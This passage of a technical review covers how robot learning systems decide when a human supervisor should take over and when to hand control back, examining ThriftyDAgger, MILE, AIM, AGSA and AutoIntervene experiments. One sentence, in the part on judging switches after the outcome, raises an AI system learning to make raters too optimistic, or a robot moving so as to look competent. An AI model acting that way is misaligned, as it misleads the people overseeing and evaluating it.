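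If the estimates are right, the extra work done while the risk fell from 0.35 to 0.18 raised the chance of success from 0.65 to 0.82. If a failure wastes 60 seconds, this saves 0.17 × 60 = 10.2 seconds on average, so waiting was the better choice if the extra work took less time than that. ThriftyDAgger doesn't estimate how long the work will take or how much time a failure would waste, so it waits whether or not waiting saves time overall.

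The thresholds also depend on the robot's own record. If a weak policy has a median risk of 70%, the software can return control when the robot has a 69% chance of failing. With a strong policy whose median risk is 2%, the supervisor has to keep working even when the risk is only 3%.

These risk tests depend only on how the network ranks states by risk. If it halved every risk estimate, both risk thresholds would halve too and the switches would be the same. Hoque and colleagues therefore ask only that the network separate risky states from others. The decision rule also depends on the size of the estimates. If they were halved, the benefit of waiting in the example would appear to be 5.1 seconds instead of 10.2, which could change the rule's choice.

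The budget limits how often interventions start, but not how long they last. The novelty and risk tests each have their own 1% allowance. In the ring task, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The supervisor was still in control for 42% of the training steps, because an intervention can take a long time to bring the risk below the median for the robot's past states.

A penalty for asking is another way to limit the supervisor's work. In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion and Karaman (2023) trained a network to choose at every step whether a simulated robot should navigate alone or get help. The network earned a reward when the robot reached its destination and lost some of that reward for asking. On its own, the robot reached its destination 52% of the time. With a moderate penalty, it succeeded 91% of the time with help for 30% of the journey. Doubling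 the penalty reduced these figures to 62% and 13%. A penalty is closer to the decision rule than a quota is, because it weighs the supervisor's effort against the benefit of success.

### Results with one robot

The main experiment used one simulated arm on the ring task. Each policy started from 30 demonstrations, then trained for 10,000 steps with a person available to take over by keyboard. Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over and when to hand back control. They also tested versions of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty or risk tests. The table's counts of human actions exclude the demonstrations.

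| Result | ThriftyDAgger | Without novelty | Without risk | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions in training | 84 | 60 | 87 | 124 |
| Human actions in training | 4,153 | 2,555 | 936 | 1,705 |
| Training runs completed | 76 of 86 | 62 of 80 | 72 of 81 | 83 of 83 |
| Later success alone | 73 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
| Later success with help | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

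Both tests were useful. Without the novelty test, the system often failed to call for help in time, and the supervised robot succeeded in only 12 of 20 runs. Without the risk test, the number of interventions hardly changed, but their average length fell from 49 actions to 11. This suggests that the risk test mainly affected the hand-back, by keeping the supervisor in control for longer. However, the team also removed risk from the takeover rule, so the comparison does not isolate its effect on the hand-back.

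The claim that ThriftyDAgger chooses interventions at least as well as an expert is based on its 73 unaided successes, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much only about 2% of the time. However, each score comes from a single training run, and another run of the same method could produce a better or worse policy.

The two policies also learned from different amounts of data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better timing from the effect of more data. In successful training runs, the supervisor took 43.6 actions on average with ThriftyDAgger and 20.3 with HG-DAgger. Over all training runs, the ratio was about 2.4 to 1. More data does not guarantee a better policy, since the version of ThriftyDAgger without novelty used more human actions than HG-DAgger and did worse.

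A fairer test would give every method the same number of human actions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for takeovers in *TimelyDAgger*. They had an expert program take over at six different points while a simulated arm opened a drawer, then trained a separate policy for each point on the same number of expert actions. The policy trained on immediate takeovers succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 78% for the one trained on takeovers at step 80. Timing can therefore make a large difference by itself. But the expert always kept control until the end of the run, so the experiment didn't test when to give it back.

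People also did well while supervising when they decided for themselves when to take over and when to hand back, as in HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger completed all 83 of its training runs, whereas ThriftyDAgger failed 10 of 86 despite having a person available. Some of those 10 failures may have followed a premature hand-back, and others a missed takeover or a shortage of time. In the later test with human help, both methods succeeded every time, but HG-DAgger needed 342 human actions and ThriftyDAgger 426, even though the HG-DAgger policy performed worse without help.

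On two other tasks, ThriftyDAgger had no clear advantage in unaided success. In simulated block stacking, it succeeded in 52 of 100 unaided attempts, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger, after using about 1.5 times as many human actions in training. In the other task, a physical surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided only by camera images. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 unaided attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The two methods had used similar numbers of human actions in training, 347 and 301 respectively.

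With help available, both cable-routing policies succeeded in all 15 runs, each with six interventions. ThriftyDAgger needed 23 human actions and HG-DAgger needed 41. Automatic switching saved some human work on this task, but six interventions per method are too few to show which method times hand-backs better.

Li and colleagues later compared Reward-DAgger with ThriftyDAgger on four tasks with a physical arm. After two rounds of training with ThriftyDAgger, the success rate rose from 35% to 50% at moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, rose by five percentage points on the other two tasks, and fell from 65% to 55% at stacking blocks. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so most of these changes could be due to chance. ThriftyDAgger often called the expert during runs that were going well. Once called, the expert finished the run, so the experiments never used the hand-back rule.

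### One person and three robots

ThriftyDAgger's strongest results come from the study with ten people, three robots and a card game. Each person tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps per method.

| Average per session | ThriftyDAgger | LazyDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by the robots | 9.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Interventions | 7.9 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Human actions | 179 | 220 | 198 |
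| Time spent controlling robots (seconds) | 365 | 415 | 533 |
| Card pairs found | 33.0 | 20.9 | no game |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with LazyDAgger, and people found 58% more pairs of cards. All the policies started from 30 demonstrations, so better-trained robots probably don't explain the difference. Automatic switching doesn't explain it by itself either, because LazyDAgger also has it and did no better than HG-DAgger.

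The comparison with human timing is less fair, because people in the HG-DAgger sessions had to keep watching all three robots even while steering one. They rated this condition as more mentally demanding and frustrating than ThriftyDAgger. The robots took slightly more actions than with ThriftyDAgger (834 against 793) but completed only a little more than half as many tasks, probably because they got stuck while the person was looking elsewhere.

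The study is therefore good evidence that one person can manage several robots better when software calls for help. It provides little evidence about whether the software chooses a better moment to hand back control than a person watching one robot would. To test this, researchers would have to keep the takeovers the same, change only the hand-back rule, and count how often the robot failed afterwards.

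### When the policy changes

A value estimate is specific to one policy, so, like a briefing, it can become out of date when the policy is retrained. ThriftyDAgger updates the risk network after every run, using the new policy's actions in the training targets. This helps, but the network still needs data from the states the new policy reaches.

For that reason, the simulated robot also made ten test runs by itself after every 2,000 training steps. The surgical robot made five after every 500 steps, for a total of 15 unaided runs in an experiment with only 21 supervised ones. Such runs pose little risk in a simulator, but a physical robot may damage something while nobody is correcting it.

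In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a failure predictor is not updated, using 434 recorded runs from robot arms with four general-purpose policies. They measured the chance that a failed run would get a higher peak risk score than a successful run of the same task, so guessing would give 0.5. An unchanged predictor scored 0.62 on average on its original task, and 0.54 after a switch to another task and a different version of the policy.

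They then refitted the predictor's last layer after every run, using only whether the run had succeeded. Its average score after a switch rose to 0.66. Over the first ten runs it did no better than the unchanged predictor (both scored 0.53), so a supervisor who relied on it immediately after the switch would have had almost no useful warning. Over runs 21 to 30, it scored 0.71 and the unchanged predictor scored 0.51.

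This is a harsher test than one round of interactive imitation learning, because the task changed along with the policy. But supervised robots have a problem that these recordings did not, which is that when a person takes over, nobody finds out whether the robot would have failed, so the run no longer provides a reliable label. A supervisor who prevents more failures therefore leaves the predictor with fewer to learn from.

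Reward-DAgger's progress estimates avoid this kind of retraining because they use no information from inside the policy. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* that a fixed judge can still become less reliable. They used a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to check whether a simulated arm had placed a cube in a tray. The arm sometimes failed by holding the cube above the tray floor without letting go.

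Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The judge accepted 31.1% of these hovering failures as successes before training and 50.0% after. The trained arm tended to hold the cube lower, where the rim of the tray hid the gap beneath it. Hovering failures that the judge missed still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all runs, because the arm failed much less often. This judge assessed finished attempts, but a forecast could have the same weakness if training removes the obvious failures first.

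### Turning a risk score into a probability

Recent work tries to estimate the real probabilities of success to be used in the decision rule. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the robot succeeds. In the example from *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a robot should succeed in 80% of the trials where it reports 80% confidence.

To decide when to hand back control, the supervisor needs success estimates that are calibrated and also distinguish between states. A predictor that always gives the robot's overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate is the same before and after the supervisor's extra work. p′ − p would therefore always be zero, and a supervisor relying on it would never wait.

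Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use the Brier score, which rewards both. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. They prove that the predictor with the best possible score is the policy's value function, which ThriftyDAgger estimates. This supports ThriftyDAgger's choice of what to learn, although its network may still estimate the value function badly.

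The test used recordings of a physical arm doing 13 tasks, each with 30 successes and 30 failures. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. On tasks left out of training, an existing type of predictor scored 0.288, worse than that constant answer. With step-by-step targets like ThriftyDAgger's, it scored 0.215. On tasks included in training, the same change improved the score from 0.220 to 0.150. The method helps, but on new tasks its probabilities were only slightly more useful than assuming an even chance.

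Other predictors use the actions the robot is about to take. *ReAP* (2026) separately estimates the risk in the current state and the risk of carrying out the next part of the proposed action chunk. *Foresight* (2026) uses the current camera image, the next action chunk and a learned model of what will happen next. These predictors suit a hand-back because software can query the policy for its next chunk while the supervisor still has control.

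The resulting scores are not always probabilities. In *ReAP*, the training target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one. The target starts at 0 even if failure was already inevitable, so a low score early in a run could just mean that any failure is still some way off.

These predictors mostly learn from runs in which the robot works alone, whereas a hand-back follows a stretch of human control. That difference matters most when an estimate depends on the whole run. *VLAConf* (2026) converts unfamiliarity, u, into a probability of success,

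p = 1 / (1 + exp(αu − β)),

using values of α and β fitted to a small set of successful and failed runs. During a run, u can be either the average unfamiliarity so far or the highest. The highest value can never fall, so the estimated chance of success can never rise. If a strange state led to the takeover, a rule that waited for p to recover would never hand control back, however well the supervisor had fixed the problem. Restarting the record at each intervention would avoid this, but the software would then have to judge the robot's prospects from a few seconds of someone else's work.

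## Learning when to switch from people's own decisions

ThriftyDAgger learns its risk estimates from how the robot's runs turn out. Software can also learn from the supervisor's repeated decisions about whether the robot needs help. Three methods published in 2025 do this. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) fits a mathematical model of why people step in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* presents AIM, which learns a score for how far the robot is departing from the expert. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, 2025) presents AGSA, which trains a separate program to call for help and asks people whether each call was justified.

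| | MILE | AIM | AGSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Interventions, and periods when they leave the robot alone | Corrections | Verdicts on calls for help, and comparisons of interventions |
| Takeover | The person decides, and the model learns to predict it | Learned | Learned |
| Hand-back | No separate model | Not learned | Not learned |
| What ends an intervention | The person, with a controller | Close agreement between the robot's and the expert's actions | A fixed count of four steps |

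All three learn about takeovers, and none learns a separate rule for handing control back.

### MILE: a model of why people step in

A supervisor usually has to decide whether to take over before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. Someone who expects it to hit the jar will probably take over, but might not bother if the jar were plastic.

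MILE puts the probability that a person intervenes in state s at

Φ(Q(s, a_h) − Q̂ − c).

Q(s, a_h) is the value of the action the person would take, Q̂ is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability, so a result of zero becomes 50%. The formula resembles the decision rule for hand-backs, (p′ − p)F > c, because both weigh the benefit of human control against its downside. MILE's formula describes what people do given their beliefs, which may be wrong.

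In an invented example, the person's action is worth 5, the robot's is worth 3 and the effort of intervening is 1. Someone who predicts the robot correctly intervenes with probability Φ(1), or 84%. Someone who wrongly expects the robot's action to be worth 5 intervenes with probability Φ(−1), or 16%.

The software trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which also stands in for the person's policy during training. The other is the "mental model", which estimates what the person expects the robot to do. The software adjusts both until the formula predicts when the person was in control, and it also trains the policy to copy the person's actions. It learns from periods without an intervention too, because they suggest that the person expected the robot to do nearly as well as they would. The software discards the mental model after training, so MILE never decides when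 to switch control on a working robot.

The formula applies at every step, regardless of who is already in control. It therefore implies that people become likely to hand back control once the expected advantage of their own actions falls below c. But someone already holding the controller has made much of the effort that c represents, so a realistic model would probably need a different value of c for keeping control.

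Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a physical arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. The starting policy could not do the task. After four rounds of training, each using three runs with interventions, the policy succeeded 80% of the time, while the alternatives barely improved.

Ten people then supervised the same task after watching three runs of the starting policy. They intervened about 30–40% of the time, so always predicting "no intervention" would be right about 60–70% of the time. MILE predicted interventions better than both this baseline and an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds. The study did not score predictions of when people would hand control back to the robot.

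Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people have an accurate mental model of the robot, but three runs are not much to base one on. In their simulations, the artificial supervisor's mental model came from 100 runs. The supervisor also intervened according to MILE's own formula, so the simulations show only that the method works if people behave as that formula describes.

### AIM: a score for disagreement

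AIM, from the team behind Predictive Preference Learning, scores each action the robot proposes. A higher score means that an expert would be more likely to intervene. For every state in the expert's recorded data, training pushes the score of the expert's action towards −1. It pushes the score of the robot's current action towards +1 only if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a limit, ε. As the robot learns to match the expert, fewer of its actions get the +1 label and the scores fall.

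A second part of the training passes the scores back to earlier states step by step, much as ThriftyDAgger does with its value estimates, so the software can call for help before the robot gets into trouble. Without this part, success in the driving test fell from 82% to 57%.

The expert takes over when the score passes the 95th percentile of scores in states the robot has visited by itself. This threshold falls along with the scores, so falling scores don't guarantee fewer requests. In practice, the number of requests did fall. On a simple test road, AIM requested help only near some traffic cones and a roadblock after 2,000 training steps, and not at all after 4,000. ThriftyDAgger still requested help near both obstacles.

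AIM hands control back to the robot when the squared distance between the robot's action and the expert's is at most ε, which is set to the average squared distance in the expert's data. This is essentially LazyDAgger's agreement test, and it omits the risk check that ThriftyDAgger adds.

The main tests used a simulated car in heavy traffic and a grid of rooms in which the robot had to open doors to reach a goal. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps during which an expert had to act or watch.

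| Result | AIM | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: success alone | 82% | 58% | 61% |
| Driving: expert actions | 1,900 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Grid: success alone | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Grid: expert actions | 400 | 2,000 | 200 |

According to the abstract, AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in "human take-over cost and learning efficiency". That number may come from the driving success rate, which is 41% higher. AIM used only about 5% fewer expert actions in the driving test, but 80% fewer in the grid test. It is clearly better in both tests, but 40% is a poor summary of how much expert work it saves.

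The experts were trained neural networks, even in the first two runs of each experiment, when the expert stood in for a human who decides when to step in. The network took over whenever its action differed from the robot's by more than ε. The tests therefore show that AIM can learn a rule about differences between actions, but they don't show that it can learn human judgement. With human supervisors, people's choices would determine which states enter the data, but the +1 labels would still come from the distance between actions.

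The comparison also says little about hand-backs, because the team gave AIM and the other robot-gated methods the same threshold for ending an intervention.

### AGSA: asking people about each takeover

AGSA uses a separate program, the gating agent, to decide when to call a person. At each step, the agent estimates the long-term value of calling for help and of leaving the robot in control, then chooses the option with the higher value. It learns these values from two kinds of feedback. The person says whether the state required intervention and, after controlling the robot for four steps, whether this intervention went better than the previous one.

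The comparisons train a reward model, which gives each step a score. If the steps in intervention A have a total score of R_A and those in B have a total of R_B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

The gating agent's reward is the verdict on the call plus a small multiple of the scores that follow. The robot receives a penalty of −1 for whatever it did just before each call. It does not copy the person's actions, so clumsy human driving does not become part of its policy.

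The robot gets control back after four steps, whatever state it is in, and must act for at least one step before the gating agent can call again. Xue and colleagues tested other lengths on three simulated robots and tried removing or replacing parts of the method. In the table, a random policy would score about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Version of AGSA | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
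| Full method, four-step interventions | 94 | 118 | 87 |
| Two-step interventions | 78 | 117 | 88 |
| Ten-step interventions | 31 | 64 | 80 |
| No verdicts | 82 | 100 | 85 |
| No comparisons | 72 | 36 | 83 |
| Gating agent copies takeover decisions | 90 | 6 | 77 |

The length of an intervention matters a great deal for two of the robots, but AGSA does not adjust it to the situation. Xue and colleagues suggest that long interventions make the training states less like those the robot reaches alone, and give an imperfect supervisor more time to end the run by mistake. Poor control by the supervisor cannot be the whole explanation, because Hopper scored only 36 with ten-step interventions from the best of its three artificial supervisors.

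The researchers also tested AGSA in a driving simulator with students who were new to it, adding random control delays to make their driving worse. The resulting policy completed 40% of test drives, compared with 19% for the best alternative, in which people watched throughout and decided when to take over. People were involved in 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps with AGSA, compared with all 20,000 with that alternative. The students also rated AGSA as less stressful and less demanding of their concentration.

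The 7,900 steps amount to nearly 2,000 interventions of four steps each, in sessions of at most 30 minutes. People can pause the simulator, but if they judged every intervention, they can't have thought about each one for long.

### When people's decisions are wrong

MILE assumes that people predict the robot accurately, and AIM assumes that the expert behaves correctly. AGSA allows for people making bad decisions in the moment but assumes that their later judgements are accurate. If these assumptions are wrong, the software can learn people's mistakes along with their skill.

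Xue and colleagues show how this happens with an earlier method that copies people's takeover decisions. On one test drive, the method was likely to call for help at a point where the car was driving safely. They think people had been overcautious near dangerous areas, and the method had learned to do the same.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured such mistakes directly in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each watched a robot arm try to put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm to correct it. The team had planned every movement in advance, so they knew which attempts would have failed without correction. The arm would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and in 75% for the others.

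People missed 11.3% of the corrections the weak robot needed and 2.8% of those the good robot needed. They made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the good robot's successful attempts and 2.0% of the weak robot's. The team had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust the good robot more. They suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the weak one the benefit of the doubt.

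These rates matter for any method that treats the absence of a correction as approval. The weak robot would have failed in 48 of 64 attempts, and people missed about five of those failures. They also left about 16 good attempts alone, so roughly a quarter of the attempts they did not correct were failures. For the good robot, the same calculation gives about 1%. (Wang and colleagues report 4.1% and 7.1% for these shares, which do not fit their other figures.) The absence of a correction is therefore least reliable as a sign of approval early in training, when the robot is weak.

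People with the good robot also tended to step in earlier. MILE uses a fixed effort c for each task, so if a supervisor becomes stricter as the robot improves, the software could mistake the change in standards for a change in the quality of the robot's actions.

The operator's experience also matters. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. Each person could redirect the robot once per system. The team then ran the simulation forward with and without the person's instruction and compared how much of the tunnels the robot explored.

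Novices stepped in earlier than the others and were as confident as the experts, but the robot did not explore significantly more with their help than alone. In one of the four tunnel systems, it did better alone than with human help overall. Software trained on the novices' decisions would learn to interrupt a robot that was doing well, and the problem would not show up in the novices' confidence ratings. The study had only five experts, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

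A model can also be wrong about why people intervene. In their simulated-arm study, Teegavarapu and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a takeover whenever the robot's current action is poor. Only 11.4% of the moments it flagged were real interventions, compared with 8.4% for random guessing at the right overall rate. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. MILE's formula is more flexible because it uses what the person expects the robot to do instead of what it does, but it still depends only on the current state. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that people's decisions to correct a robot depend on its movements up to that point.

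This also affects which method looks best in a test with artificial supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six training methods with four real people and then with three kinds of artificial supervisor. The supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the people. The one that reacted to poor actions favoured HG-DAgger, and the one that intervened at random favoured a different method. AIM's results and most of AGSA's came from artificial experts that also reacted to differences between actions or their values, so the rankings might change with people.

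Copying people's decisions to hand control back could work less well than copying their decisions to take over, because people have less information when they hand control back. Software trained on the rescue-robot operators' button presses, for example, would also have learned their habits and personal preferences.

### Judging a switch after the outcome

Judging a decision afterwards could correct some of these mistakes, because a person looking back may be able to see what had to be guessed under pressure. For example, one of the tunnel robot's expert supervisors said after stepping in that the robot would probably have recovered on its own if given more time.

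Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) build a training method on this idea in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. If someone takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask supervisors after each intervention roughly how late they had stepped in. The software uses the answers to work out which earlier actions were to blame and trains the policy to avoid them. In simulation, this worked better than methods that ignore the delay. The method depends on people knowing in hindsight how late they were, which is plausible, but Zhu and colleagues do not test this separately.

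*RLHS* (2025), which is not about robotics, argues that when people rate an AI system by what they expect to happen, training on those ratings can reward the system for making them too optimistic. It shows mathematically that letting people see simulated outcomes before they rate generally reduces this problem. A robot trained on supervisors' expectations could have a similar incentive to move in a way that looks competent.

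AGSA's gating agent did far better on Walker2D than one that copied takeover decisions (118 against 6). Hindsight can't explain this gain, because the artificial supervisors' verdicts came from the same calculation as their decisions and so added no new information. The gain must have come from the comparisons and from learning long-term values. The table supports this, because removing the comparisons hurt performance more than removing the verdicts did. AGSA beat the copying method in the driving test with students too, but it also trained the robot differently.

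Even with real people, AGSA's verdicts lack full hindsight, because the people still have to guess how the robot would have done without them. The tunnel study could determine this only because a simulator can run the same scene twice.

A hand-back is different because the supervisor can watch what the robot does next. If it fails within a few seconds, the supervisor can say whether they let go too early or something unrelated went wrong. This makes hand-backs the better place to collect verdicts, but AGSA doesn't collect any there. The verdicts would still be incomplete, because a success doesn't show whether the robot could have managed with less help. The decision may also have been good even if the robot fails, since a robot with a 90% chance of success will fail after about one good hand-back in ten.

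None of these studies ran a direct test, which would record when supervisors hand control back to the robot, ask them for a verdict once it has finished or failed, and train one system on the decisions and another on the verdicts.

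## AutoIntervene: automatic hand-back tested against a person's judgement

AutoIntervene, published by Tang and Zhi in August 2026, compared two ways for an operator to supervise a real two-armed robot. In one, the operator decided when to take over and when to hand control back. In the other, software made both decisions. The team retrained the robot's policy on the corrections from each arrangement and compared the resulting policies on seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing objects into a box with a lid.

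### Smooth movement after a mistake

The policies in this study output chunks of 100 actions, or about 3.3 seconds of movement. They learned from successful demonstrations, so they tend to keep producing demonstration-like movements after something has gone wrong. If the gripper closes beside a peg instead of around it, the next chunk may still be a clean lift and move to the box.

Some failures are more erratic. According to *VLA-FAIL* (2026), failing policies generally lack a consistent plan, so the part of a chunk that the robot has not yet carried out often conflicts with the next chunk. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) used one detector for these inconsistent plans and another for policies that confidently do the wrong thing. Together, the two detectors caught 18% more failures than either did alone.

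A person watching the arm may miss both kinds of failure. Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewind-IL* that robots typically average overlapping chunks to move more smoothly. This averaging probably also hides some of the disagreement between the chunks. A second or two of smooth movement after a hand-back is therefore weak evidence that the robot is doing the right thing.

### Checking proposals in the background

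While the operator is controlling the robot, the policy keeps receiving camera images and proposing action chunks, but the robot does not carry them out. The software can therefore check what the policy would do if the operator let go now. AutoIntervene compares the policy's proposal with the runs it learned from. LazyDAgger also queries the policy during an intervention, but it compares the policy's action with the supervisor's. Under AutoIntervene, a policy that would grasp a part from the left can pass the test while the operator is grasping it from the right, as long as the training data include a similar grasp from the left.

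The software builds a memory from all the policy's training data, initially 30 demonstrations per task. Each entry pairs the camera images from one moment with the 40 actions that followed, about 1.3 seconds of movement. The check has four steps:

1. The software compares the current images with those in the memory. There is one camera above the table and one on each wrist, and an entry's similarity score comes from whichever view matches worst. A good match from above can't make up for a wrist camera that shows an empty gripper.
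2. It keeps the 16 most similar entries.
3. For each arm, it selects the three of these entries whose movements are closest to the first 40 actions of the proposal.
4. It uses the results for the arm with the worse match. The average distance between the movements is the "action risk", and the average image similarity of the same three entries is the "visual support".

The distance between a proposed movement A and a recorded movement A′ is

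‖(A − A′) / σ‖,

where σ is the standard deviation of each component of the recorded actions. Dividing by σ means that a small difference matters more in a joint that usually varies little.

A proposal is acceptable if its visual support is high enough and the action risk, averaged over the last five checks, is low enough. The robot gets control back after two acceptable proposals in a row. During an intervention, the software checks 30 times per second, so these two proposals are only a thirtieth of a second apart. Requiring the second one filters out a momentary glitch but adds little evidence about the rest of the task. But each proposal covers 1.3 seconds of movement, whereas LazyDAgger compares a single action.

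### Where to search and how strict to be

Camera images from different phases of a task can look alike. A gripper above an open box may look much the same on its way in as on its way out, although the right next movement is different. The software therefore searches only nearby phases of the task while the policy controls the robot. When the policy gains control, the software finds the best visual match in each recorded run and keeps the 16 runs that match best. It then searches only a window of 40 entries in each run, starting at the match. The windows move forward as the task progresses and never go back.

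This also helps the software detect when a robot keeps repeating a failed grasp. The windows keep advancing, and the system calls the operator when they have all reached the ends of their runs. The team tested this by lowering an object so that it looked much the same on camera but the gripper missed it. The system called the operator in all ten trials, compared with three in ten when the windows could not advance.

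When the operator is driving, the software searches the whole memory, because the operator may have moved the task to a different phase. This lets the robot resume from any phase that resembles a successful run.

The wider search could also accept a movement from the wrong phase. Suppose the operator has just packed the box and closed the lid, and the policy proposes opening it, as it would at the start of the task. The memory contains many examples of that movement, and the software no longer rules them out for belonging to an earlier phase, although the cameras may show that the table is now empty.

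Tang and Zhi set the thresholds using six additional successful demonstrations, which they kept out of the training data and the memory. The software runs the current policy on the recorded images and scores its proposals, once with the nearby search and once with the full search. For a takeover, a proposal is unacceptable if its visual support is in the lowest 5% of these scores or its action risk is in the highest 5%. The hand-back test is stricter, with both limits at 30%.

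About 30% of the moments in a successful demonstration fail the visual test, and about 30% fail the action test. Roughly 30% to 60% fail at least one, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The software can therefore keep the operator in control at many moments when the robot is in no trouble, although the wait may be short if the next moment passes both tests.

After each round of retraining, the team rebuilds the memory and recalculates the thresholds for the new policy. Someone still has to choose the 5% and 30% limits, but Tang and Zhi used the same limits for every task.

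### Manual and automatic switching on seven tasks

For each task, both arrangements started with the same policy and had two rounds of corrections. In each round, the team kept the operator's corrections from five successful supervised runs and retrained the policy on these and the earlier data. They then tested each policy in 25 runs without help. The table shows the results after the second round and the operator's total time driving the robot over both rounds.

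| Task | Success, manual | Success, automatic | Operator time, manual (seconds) | Operator time, automatic (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking apart a pegged object | 56% | 72% | 286.9 | 127.1 |
| Passing a potato between hands | 80% | 76% | 74.2 | 50.2 |
| Folding a towel | 100% | 96% | 144.8 | 140.4 |
| Packing a towel and pegs in a bag | 36% | 60% | 266.5 | 171.0 |
| Packing a box with a lid | 92% | 100% | 246.7 | 130.2 |
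| Sorting wooden plants into slots | 56% | 72% | 157.1 | 128.9 |
| Packing a towel in a box | 60% | 84% | 83.3 | 112.3 |
| Average | 68.6% | 80.0% | 179.9 | 122.9 |

On average, automatic switching produced better policies and took 32% less of the operator's time. Manual switching did better on the potato and towel-folding tasks, but only by one run out of 25 on each. Automatic switching did better on the other five tasks, by two to six runs.

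Across the seven tasks, policies trained with automatic switching succeeded in 140 of 175 test runs, and those trained with manual switching succeeded in 120. If the two sets of policies were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. This estimate accounts for chance variation in the test runs but not in the ten supervised runs that supplied each policy's corrections.

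Both arrangements did better than collecting more demonstrations. Ten extra demonstrations per task took about 466 seconds to record on average, and the policies trained on them succeeded 56.0% of the time, up from 30.9% for the original policies.

The operator times include only time spent driving. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) notes that operators of its own system also spend time supervising the robot while it works alone. With manual switching, the operator has to watch the whole run. Automatic switching could therefore save more time than the table shows, but Tang and Zhi did not measure this.

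AutoIntervene also tested three rounds of automatic switching on two longer tasks. Success rose from 28% to 88% at packing two towels in a box, and from 8% to 48% at packing two towels and a cable in a bag. On the first task, the method reached final success rates of 80% and 92% with two other ways of generating action chunks. These experiments did not include manual switching.

### Did the operator hold on for too long?

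Tang and Zhi suggest that automatic switching works better because it ends interventions sooner. An operator has to judge when the robot has recovered and then press a button, so they may keep controlling the robot in states that the policy can already handle. The extra recordings go into the new training data, leaving a smaller share for the corrections the policy needs.

This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. The software controlled the takeovers as well as the hand-backs, so better takeovers could produce the same result. In the *TimelyDAgger* experiment, changing only the moment of takeover nearly doubled a policy's success rate. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to wait until progress has stalled before taking over. An operator who waits through several failed grasps may have more to correct, which would lengthen the intervention even if the hand-back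 came at the ideal moment.

Automatic takeovers can also improve a policy without any hand-backs. In Li and colleagues' tests of Reward-DAgger on a physical arm, the expert always finished the run after taking over, and average success on four tasks still rose from 49% to 64% after two rounds. The tests did not compare automatic takeovers with ones chosen by a person, so they don't show whether automatic takeovers or automatic hand-backs made the difference for AutoIntervene.

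The operator times don't settle the matter either, because Tang and Zhi report only the total. It works out at about 18 seconds per supervised run with manual switching and 12 with automatic switching, but the operator could have saved those 6 seconds through shorter interventions or fewer of them. Shorter human control can't explain the improvement when the robot packed a towel in a box, because the operator drove for 35% longer with automatic switching. The policy succeeded 84% of the time on that task, compared with 60% with manual switching.

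It's also unclear whether extra human driving harms the policy. In *RaC*, Hu and colleagues deliberately had operators complete the failed step, and argue that these recordings strengthen what the policy has learned about familiar states. Both teams could be right if extra driving is useful during a step the policy often fails and wasteful during one it has mastered.

Manual hand-backs can produce good policies. In *I3L*, the operator takes over by touching a grip and hands control back by releasing it. A short delay keeps a briefly loosened grip from returning control by accident. After four rounds, the policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on each of eight tasks and averaged 93.9%. But each policy learned from 100 supervised runs instead of ten, and the robots and tasks were different.

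Ai and colleagues also found large differences between operators. Three people supervised a robot arm hanging a mug. In the first round, one was in control for 34.6% of the time and the other two for about 16%. AutoIntervene's advantage could therefore depend heavily on who does the manual switching, and Tang and Zhi leave testing with more operators to future work.

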